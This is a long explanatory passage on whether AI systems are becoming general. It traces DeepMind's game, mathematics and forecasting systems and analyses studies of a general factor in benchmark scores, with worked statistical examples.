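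An observer in 2021 would therefore have done better to ask whether a company let some of its researchers train large models with no product attached, and gave them enough chips. Prasad's essay would have suggested that Amazon did. According to Eric, Amazon had the researchers, but they often lacked the time and chips for this work.

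## DeepMind's game and mathematics systems

DeepMind's researchers had the freedom that Alexa's researchers lacked. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, its stated goal was AGI, and Google's parent company had put billions into it by 2021, according to *Did DeepMind just make a big step toward more human-like A.I.?* (Kahn, 2021). But its best-known early systems played games. Between 2016 and 2019, each new version needed less information about its game in advance, so the learning method became more general, but each trained network still played only one game.

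### AlphaGo

Deep Blue's approach to chess doesn't work for Go, where a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. Nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for Go. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) replaced the hand-written function with neural networks trained in three stages.

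The first network learned to predict expert players' moves from 30 million positions on an internet Go server. It was right 57 percent of the time on new positions, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier program. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. Training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely, and the improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games.

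Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. At first it memorised the results of human games, because successive positions in one game are almost identical and share a result. The researchers solved this by generating 30 million games of self-play and taking a single position from each.

The finished program, AlphaGo, searched ahead using the first network to suggest moves to examine and the other to judge the resulting positions. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Many people had expected such a win to take at least another ten years. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

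### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games in 2017 and learned only by playing itself. Its design still relied on a special feature of Go: rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of a position. Later that year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented AlphaZero, which didn't rely on this feature, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except for the amount of randomness that made the program explore unusual moves.

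AlphaZero has one network, which starts with random parameters. For any position it gives a probability p to each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training repeats a loop:

1. The program searches from the current position by running 800 simulations. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates.
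2. The program chooses a move, favouring those that the search visited most. It then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends with a result z.
3. The training program adjusts the network so that p comes closer to the search's choices and v comes closer to z. The adjusted network plays the next games.

In simplified form, each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

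Q + P / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average value so far (0 if the search hasn't tried it), P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of visits. A made-up example with ten simulations shows how this improves on the network's first guess.

| Move | Network's probability | Value the search finds | Visits | New training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1 | 2 | 20% |
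| B | 35% | 0.5 | 8 | 80% |
| C | 5% | not tried | 0 | 0% |

The search starts with A because the network rates it higher than B. After two visits, A's score is 0.1 + 0.6/3 = 0.30, below B's 0.35, so the search tries B. B leads to much better positions, so it receives all the remaining visits. Training then raises the network's rating of B, so the next search can start there and use its simulations to look further ahead.

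The quantity that training reduces is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

where π is each move's share of the visits. If the network had estimated v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is 0.94 in the example and would fall to 0.50 if the network's probabilities matched the visits exactly. The last term keeps the parameters θ small.

AlphaZero was stronger than the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network was much better at picking out the moves worth examining.

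AlphaZero needed a lot of computing power for those four hours, using 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network and 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the practice games. DeepMind was thus using a chip designed for voice search to do research that wasn't needed for any product.

### One method and many networks

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on machine learning in games, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. That is true of the method, but Silver and colleagues trained "a separate instance" for each game, each from random parameters, so nothing learned in chess helped with shogi. The chess network takes a description of an 8-by-8 board and chooses among 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network takes a 19-by-19 board and chooses among 362, so the chess network could not accept a Go position as input.

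AlphaZero still needed the rules, which it used to work out the board after each imagined move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules in the search with learned predictions. MuZero turns what it observes into a list of numbers called a hidden state. One learned function takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and any points the move would score. Another uses the hidden state to suggest moves and estimate the eventual result.

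MuZero's training only requires its hidden states to be useful for predicting points, good moves and results. They don't have to describe the board or the screen, so they can leave out scenery that doesn't affect the game. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly better at Go. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the best earlier program on 42 of them.

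| System | Human games | Design specific to the game | Rules used in the search | Games the method learned | Games each trained network played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | yes | yes | yes | Go | 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | yes | yes | Go | 1 |
| AlphaZero | no | very little | yes | Go, chess, shogi | 1 |
| MuZero | no | very little | no | these three and 57 Atari games | 1 |

MuZero meets one of the milestones that researchers suggested to the American government in 2016, the replacement of several methods by a single one. This is good evidence about the method, since Atari games look nothing like Go and the method could easily have failed on them. But every game in the table gives a clear score and allows millions of practice attempts at little cost. Another program also had to run the real games and report the points to MuZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method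 does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

In 2021, DeepMind tried to make the trained system itself general. Its researchers trained agents on a vast number of simple games, such as moving coloured objects or hiding one from another player, in a simulated world called XLand. The agents could then play new games in that world without further training. The head of an industrial AI company called the result "the G in AGI". Max Jaderberg, who led the project, told Kahn that researchers should stop pursuing top performance in one narrow field and aim for wide performance, even if that meant losing some skill.

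Jaderberg was right about what to look for. XLand was a more informative sign of general AI than another superhuman game player would have been, but its new games all took place in the same simulated world with the same few kinds of object. The systems that became general learned from text, which covers far more than XLand did.

### Cooling data centres and compressing video

In July 2016, four months after the match with Lee Sedol, DeepMind announced its first large saving for Google. Evans and Gao (2016) reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling at a live data centre by 40 percent. Overhead, meaning all the energy that doesn't go to the computers, fell by 15 percent. If a data centre uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, a 15 percent cut in overhead saves 1.8 units, or about 1.6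 percent of total energy use, which is still a lot of electricity at Google's scale.

Evans and Gao wrote that the differences between data centres required "a general intelligence framework". They built neural networks that predicted energy use, temperature and pressure from data that thousands of sensors had already collected. The networks did not learn by self-play, so the energy saving was not evidence that AlphaGo's method worked outside games.

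The first version recommended actions for human operators to carry out. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes a later version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, this version compared possible actions, rejected those with low confidence estimates and checked the rest against safety limits. Average savings in the first months were about 30 percent, limited partly because the engineers had deliberately kept the system within a narrow range of settings.

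DeepMind tested MuZero on video compression. A compression program has to decide how much detail to discard from each frame, and saving data on one frame leaves more for the others. DeepMind turned this into a game by combining quality and file size into a single score. According to Fortune (2022), MuZero got a point if it beat its own previous best score on the same video and nothing if it didn't. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mankowitz, Broshear and colleagues (2022) found that this method made files 6.28 percent smaller on average at the same quality. Google DeepMind (2023) reports a saving of 4 percent on YouTube.

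MuZero's method carried over to a commercial problem, video compression, where a saving of a few percent is useful because video makes up most internet traffic. But the engineers had to frame compression as a game and then train a network that could only compress video. A company that wanted to use MuZero for customer service could not have done the same, because it would have had no score to train the system on.

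### AlphaProof and the 2024 Olympiad

Mathematics can also be treated as a game. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a mathematician states a theorem and then applies "tactics", small steps that simplify what remains to be proved. Lean checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that treats tactics as moves and a finished proof as a win. It searches for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for chess moves.

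Unlike chess, mathematics has no single starting position from which a program can generate all its practice. The researchers therefore collected about a million problems in ordinary language and used a version of Gemini to turn them into 80 million formal ones. Mistranslated problems were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. This stage took the equivalent of about 20 days on 4,000 TPUs.

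Unlike AlphaZero, which started from nothing, AlphaProof first learned from existing text and proofs. The researchers trained its network, a Transformer with 3 billion parameters, to predict the next token in 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants, such as simpler cases, and trained on those until it could solve the original.

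In 2024 DeepMind tested two systems on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, which works only on geometry, solved a fourth in 19 seconds. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the system could solve 84 percent of the competition's geometry problems from the previous 25 years. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

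DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, a silver medal and one point short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem it solved. Several problems also asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. For these, the special-purpose AlphaProof relied on Gemini, a general-purpose model, to suggest hundreds of possible answers, then quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

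### Gemini at the 2025 Olympiad

A year later Google entered Gemini itself, using a version with an extended reasoning mode called Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions at once before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it scored 35 points and reached the gold-medal standard.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
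|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Form of input | formal languages, after translation by experts | the official problems in ordinary language |
| Time | from 19 seconds to three days per problem | within the contest's limit of 4.5 hours per session |
| Form of solutions | formal proofs | proofs in ordinary language, which Olympiad coordinators graded |
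| Training specific to mathematics | nearly all of it | extra training on reasoning and proofs, on top of a general model |

Gemini also had access to a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and its instructions included hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. The problems also differed from those of 2024, so the seven-point gap doesn't measure how much better one approach is. The other rows are more informative. Gemini did not need experts to translate the problems, and it worked under the same time limit as the students. It could also do many things besides mathematics.

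The speed of the change surprised specialists. The Nature paper on AlphaProof describes the Olympiad as "out of reach for current LLMs", but Gemini had won its gold medal four months before the journal published the paper in November 2025.

AlphaProof and Gemini were trained in more similar ways than the table suggests. Both first learned to predict text that people had written, then improved by reinforcement learning, which means training on the results of their own attempts. Hubert and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that more reinforcement learning improves reasoning in language models. AlphaGo followed the same order in 2016, imitating experts before it played against itself. The general-purpose models returned to learning from people first, although AlphaZero's method of starting without human examples had seemed more general. A program can discover good play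 in a board game from the rules alone, but there are no such rules from which it could discover English or which mathematical questions people care about.

How much DeepMind's game systems influenced the later models is uncertain, because reinforcement learning is decades older than AlphaGo. But some of the same people worked on both. Edward Lockhart, who helped lead the 2025 Olympiad team, had worked on MuZero and AlphaProof. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, co-wrote the AlphaGo paper.

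### Open problems in 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions, but the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous problem in mathematics, had been open since 1859 when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had long known that none of these other zeros was more than 1/2 away from the line, and AI had recently reduced that distance to 3/8 (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

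The Riemann proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians checked it with several programs within a day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

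Alpöge says he found the Riemann proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Claude is a general-purpose model, so the proof did not come from a system built only for mathematics, such as AlphaProof. Alpöge's phrase doesn't show how much he contributed himself, and Anthropic may have given Claude extra mathematical training, as Google did with Gemini, but Claude would still be a general-purpose system either way.

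Lean remained important, but its role changed. AlphaProof's network could act only by proposing steps in Lean. A general-purpose model can write Lean as it writes any other programming language, and Lean, a special-purpose program, then checks the work.

Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so developers can train a model on as many attempts as their computing budget allows. The Riemann proof is very strong evidence of ability in mathematics, but weaker evidence of ability in fields such as cancer treatment, where answers take longer to check.

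### Where a dedicated model still leads

In weather forecasting, by contrast, the most accurate predictions of storms' paths in 2026 came from a special-purpose system, DeepMind's hurricane model. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model beat every other publicly available forecast of storms' paths, including the official one from the US National Hurricane Center. Its errors five days ahead were up to 30 percent smaller than the official forecast's.

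The season's first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, came ashore near Destin, Florida, in early October. Conventional models first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

In predicting storm strength, the model only matched the official forecast, and a method that combines the best models and corrects their biases did better than both. Its predictions for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, were the most accurate overall, but at first they changed a lot from one run to the next. Human forecasters prefer to change a forecast gradually, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate, because officials use it to decide on evacuations.

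Machine learning alone was not enough for accurate forecasts. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm paths well but predicted storm strength less accurately than a simple historical average. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to a third in tests on the previous season. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes how differences among the AI models showed up again after Isaias.

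A dedicated model does so well here largely because of the data. Weather agencies have decades of records of temperature, pressure, wind and humidity, taken at regular intervals for points all over the globe. Each record shows what followed the one before, so a network can learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere without labels, as a language model learns to predict the next word. The physics is also the same every year, so old records help predict new storms.

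Very little of this information exists as text. Even a general-purpose model trained on every hurricane textbook would lack the millions of measurements that determine where a particular storm will go. Forecasters also need numerical output, and many runs from slightly different starting conditions to judge how uncertain a forecast is. DeepMind's newest experimental version produces 64 forecasts at a time. A network designed for this one job can do that without using computation to support writing or programming.

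The published comparisons are with other weather models and human forecasters, so they don't directly measure DeepMind's lead over general-purpose models. But broad knowledge of language should help least where the useful data are measurements that nobody has written about. DeepMind's lead may also matter less to users than it seems, because a general-purpose model can get a forecast from the weather model and explain it, just as Alexa+ uses other companies' services.

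## Whether scores on different tasks rise together

A record score on one task, like that of DeepMind's hurricane model, is no evidence of breadth. Psychologists study breadth by checking whether people who do well on one test also do well on others. Several groups have done the same with AI models and found an even stronger correlation than in people, though they disagree about the cause.

### The general factor

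The method goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he compared how small groups of schoolchildren and adults scored on different tests. He found that people who did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and proposed that one general ability explained this. Later studies found the same pattern in many populations. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests as about 0.45 to 0.50.

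A correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise in exact proportion, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. This made-up table gives five models' scores on three tests.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 65 |

The average is 40 in maths and 50 in coding. To correlate the two, multiply each model's distance from one average by its distance from the other, and add up the results:

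(−20)(−10) + (−10)(−20) + 0 × 0 + 10 × 10 + 20 × 20 = 900

The largest possible total for scores this spread out is 1,000, so the correlation is 0.90. The same calculation gives 0.90 for maths and law, and 0.80 for coding and law.

Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. It first puts the tests on a common scale, so that each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 and the three together have 3. The best weights here are nearly equal, 0.59 for maths and 0.57 for each of the others. The resulting sum, the first principal component, has a variance of 2.73, which is 91 percent of the total. When one component dominates and every test has a positive weight in it, researchers speak of a general factor. (A related method, factor analysis, tries to leave out variation peculiar to a single test, so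 its percentages differ somewhat.)

If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the best weights are equal, and the first component's share of the variance is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Each test contributes its own variance of 1, plus its correlation r with each of the other K − 1 tests. Four tests with r = 0.90 give (1 + 3 × 0.90) / 4, or 92.5 percent. Four uncorrelated tests (r = 0) still give 25 percent.

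The share therefore depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely their scores correlate. With r = 0.5, it is 62.5 percent for four tests and 51 percent for forty. A study that uses few tests will report a larger general factor than one that uses many, even if the models are equally consistent in both.

### How closely AI scores agree

Ilić and Gignac applied the method to 591 language models and 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, averaging 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

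Part of this difference may come from the tests. Some had more than a thousand questions, which would exhaust a person, and luck affects scores less in a long test. But the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests. The set also had no spatial tests, and including some might have lowered the correlations. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics benchmark, so a test's subject doesn't always predict which other scores will rise with it.

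Other collections of tests give similar results. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 81.5 percent of the variation among 83 models in six kinds of creative task. It still accounts for 76.8 percent after the researchers adjust for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent for another dataset. Up to two smaller components in that dataset were also larger than chance would produce.

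Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large public database of benchmark results, compared models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test would.

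This agreement encouraged Epoch AI to combine the results into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and uses the same S-shaped curve as Google's click predictor:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. On the paper's scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a made-up benchmark with D = 2.1 and α = 3, the formula predicts a score of 18 percent for GPT-4 and 84 percent for GPT-5.

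A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. The 2025 version covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models can still be compared if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the index now uses 41 benchmarks, and its values are rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

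The index assumes a single dimension of ability, so the evidence for one has to come from how well the index fits the scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 known scores, its predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, and some of the errors had a clear pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

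Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same kind of data. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its main weights were all positive and similar in size. This looks much weaker than the 91 percent in the made-up example, but Epoch AI used many more benchmarks than the three in that example. It also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look more consistent than they were.

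The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the author named the component "Claudiness".

### Is the general factor weakening?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute argued in April 2026 that AI models had become less alike in their abilities. He collected published scores for 39 models and compared successive periods using four tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The table's fourth column gives the share that the formula predicts from the average correlation.

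| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share from the formula | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92.5% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

In the first three rows, the formula gives almost exactly the reported share, so the share adds little information beyond the average correlation. The correlations in the last row probably varied more.

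Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 the laboratories were all training larger networks on more text, which raised every score together, and that they afterwards began to specialise in reasoning, programming and the use of tools. This is plausible, but the fall to 64 percent is based on only four models. According to an appendix to the paper, the usual significance test can't be applied to so few. With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random.

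The tests had also become too easy. When every model gets about 95 percent of the questions right, the remaining differences are mostly luck, so correlations fall even if the underlying abilities still rise together. Krakauer has somewhat better evidence. Across five tests, including one of graduate-level science, the share fell from 92 to 77 percent between the second and third periods, though with seven models in each period, which is still very few.

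Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, which he interpreted as trade-offs between abilities. Much of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. All five tests had nearly equal weights in the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to be about −1/4, and Krakauer found −0.24. Individual pairs may still be informative, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which continued to rise together.

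A larger dataset from July 2026 shows no sign of a collapse. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) uses 421 model configurations from a public leaderboard, counting the same model with different reasoning settings separately. Among the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance, and no other component exceeded what random data would produce. The average correlation was 0.79. With four tests instead of 12, that correlation would give a first-component share of about 84 percent, between the shares for Krakauer's second and third periods. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and Zhu's models may cover a wider range of release dates, which would push correlations up.

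Zhu mainly wanted to know whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require software tools, measure something that academic tests miss. The four benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule he had fixed in advance. He then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81 percent.

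The gain was small but too consistent to be easily explained by chance. It also appeared on the other eight benchmarks, so a single number misses some real structure that is not specific to paid work. The result depended on the prediction method. Three factors did better than a single number with linear methods, which add up weighted inputs, but worse with decision trees, which fitted the data less well overall.

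### What else could make scores rise together

Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Release dates have a similar effect on AI benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test will rank models released that far apart in the same order, which raises the correlation between tests. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only a year or so of releases.

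One remedy is to estimate how fast scores on each test rise over time and then compare models only by how far they are above or below that trend. When Krakauer did this for 19 models and five tests, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu's factor analysis of his own data showed a fall from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. He had decided beforehand to count only a fall of at least 15 points, so he reported the 14.9-point fall as a failed test. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

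Newer models are better, so this adjustment removes some genuine progress along with the distortion. The adjusted figures show only whether a model that is good for its time at one task is also good for its time at others, which is usually the case.

Model size is a related problem. In Ilić and Gignac's data, models with more parameters tended to have more general ability (a correlation of 0.54), though the gains shrank at larger sizes. Kearns (2025) argued in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. Zhu reports that the average correlation on Kearns's set of tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the scores' usual relation to size.

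Nearly all of the models also learn from much of the same web text, which includes law, medicine and computer code. A developer who doubles the amount of text usually adds more of all three. Scores in the three subjects would then rise together even if nothing the model learned about law helped it with medicine.

Developers also know which benchmarks people will look at. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 listed results on nineteen, and a company that wants to lead such a table has a reason to work on every benchmark in it. Epoch AI warns that its index may overestimate models whose developers target benchmarks this way, and sees some evidence that the practice is more common among models whose parameters anyone can download. Some models have even been trained on the test questions.

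Some studies also count near-copies of the same model as separate evidence. Ilić and Gignac cut the 3,862 models in the repository they used to 591, partly to avoid this. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a similar leaderboard and point out that many were slightly altered versions of a few originals, which makes the results look more precise than they are. They too found a general factor, along with separate factors for individual benchmarks, and better results on one benchmark sometimes went with worse results on another.

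Work aimed at known benchmarks is a more serious problem than larger networks or more varied text, because it could by itself make scores rise together in models that are no better at anything else. If larger networks and more varied text make a model better at everything, they may be the causes of its generality, and correcting for them would remove the generality one hoped to measure.

Simple tests that developers have paid less attention to are therefore useful. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor among 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks, then gave ten leading models tests that psychologists use on patients. In one, the model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening any box already shown to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given only a picture of the boxes, and 0.99 when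 also given a written description. People with the same record of earlier moves scored 0.98. Scores on the new tests did correlate with scores on the standard ones, but a model with a high general score could still do badly on an easy task.

### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI offers two explanations of the general factor. In what the essay calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Developers fund all of this work because customers want models that can do everything, so scores still rise together.

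Suppose a company's new model scores 10 points higher than the old one in both maths and law. A single improvement could have raised both scores, or one team could have bought thousands of maths problems while another hired lawyers to write examples. The scores would be the same either way. If the richest companies can afford the most work on every subject, their models will lead on every test, and a factor analysis will find a strong general factor even if no general ability caused it.

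The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar objection to Spearman in 1916. He showed that a general factor can arise if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests happen to share some of them. Suppose there are 100 independent abilities and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will have about 25 in common, which gives a correlation of 25/50, or 0.5. That is close to the correlation between people's test scores, although none of the 100 abilities is general.

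Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and on tasks that a model carries out by itself, and its models did not become as strong at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still did better at software than expected from their general scores. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores. A closing gap would fit either world, because Anthropic may have started to work harder on mathematics.

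The essay treats developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. Developers would have less reason to buy data for one industry after another if progress in any of them carried over to the rest. But this evidence is still indirect, since they may be buying the data because such training carries over well.

Scores on different tasks have risen together in some AI systems but not in others. Early large language models improved at many tasks at once, while AlphaGo could only play Go.

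Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with an unusual benchmark that developers could not have prepared for. If scores on it followed the general factor closely, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders can't see a model's training data, so it is hard for them to tell what counts as unusual for that model. The new benchmarks that become known are also a biased sample, because people pay more attention to those on which the best models fail. A more direct approach is to change a model's training on one task and measure its performance on others.

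The answer affects what we can infer from a good result on one task. In the deep world, an unexpected jump in a general-purpose model's mathematics scores would suggest that it had also improved at law and programming, while in the contingent world it would suggest only that the company had worked on mathematics. Models could keep improving at all of these tasks in either world, but in the contingent one each gain would need its own effort, and progress would slow if the money ran out.

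### Systems with no score on most tests

All of these studies compare models that can at least attempt most of the tests. Meta's advert model, GEM, can't read a law question, so it has no score to compare. Epoch AI gives a model an index value only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field. Even for language models, the index covers only subjects for which it has tests. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to make a cybersecurity version because the general index had almost none on that subject (*Domain-specific ECI*).

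One could give narrow systems a zero on every test they can't attempt. Three made-up specialists, for Go, adverts and weather, might then each score 90 on their own test and 0 on the other two. The correlation between any two tests would be −0.5, and the general factor would disappear. Because the general factor depends on which systems are in the table, a strong one among chatbots is no evidence about whether an advert ranker is becoming general.

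Even a universal general factor would not mean unlimited ability. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) compares it to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to do well at other physical tests, so an analysis would find a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest person cannot breathe underwater.

To assess a single narrow system, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on which other systems it is compared with. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes one based on task difficulty. A system is fully general by this measure if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. A system that solves some very hard problems but fails easy ones of another kind is less general.

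They plot the proportion of tasks a system solves, ψ, against difficulty, h. Its capability Ψ is the area under this curve. Its spread measures how far the curve departs from a clean step:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Generality is 1/S. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder. Its capability is 5 and M is 12.5, so its spread S is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. Another system solves every task in half of the subjects, however hard, and none in the other half. Its capability is also 5, and its average score would be the same as the first system's, but M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2.

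Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the measure on a test in which people and programs continue a series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but missed easy ones that followed other patterns. They scored well on capability but were less general than most of the 48 people. The researchers also applied the measure to 419 programs that identify iris species from petal and sepal size. Most scored as quite general, but only at sorting irises, so the result depends heavily on which tasks the researcher includes.

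To test an advert ranker, the set would have to include many tasks that have nothing to do with adverts. If the ranker excelled at one kind of task in a hundred, at every level of difficulty, its capability would be only 0.1 on the same scale. Its generality, adjusted for its low capability, would be 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, because the difficulty of a task would not affect whether the ranker succeeded. Repeating the measurement for each new version would show whether the ranker had begun to do any of the easy tasks outside its field.

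Engineers could also measure how strongly changes in a ranker's accuracy from one version to the next are correlated across apps, countries and types of advert. Meta presumably has the data to do this for GEM. A high correlation would show that improvements spread within advertising. That would be useful to the business, but it would not be a sign of general AI.

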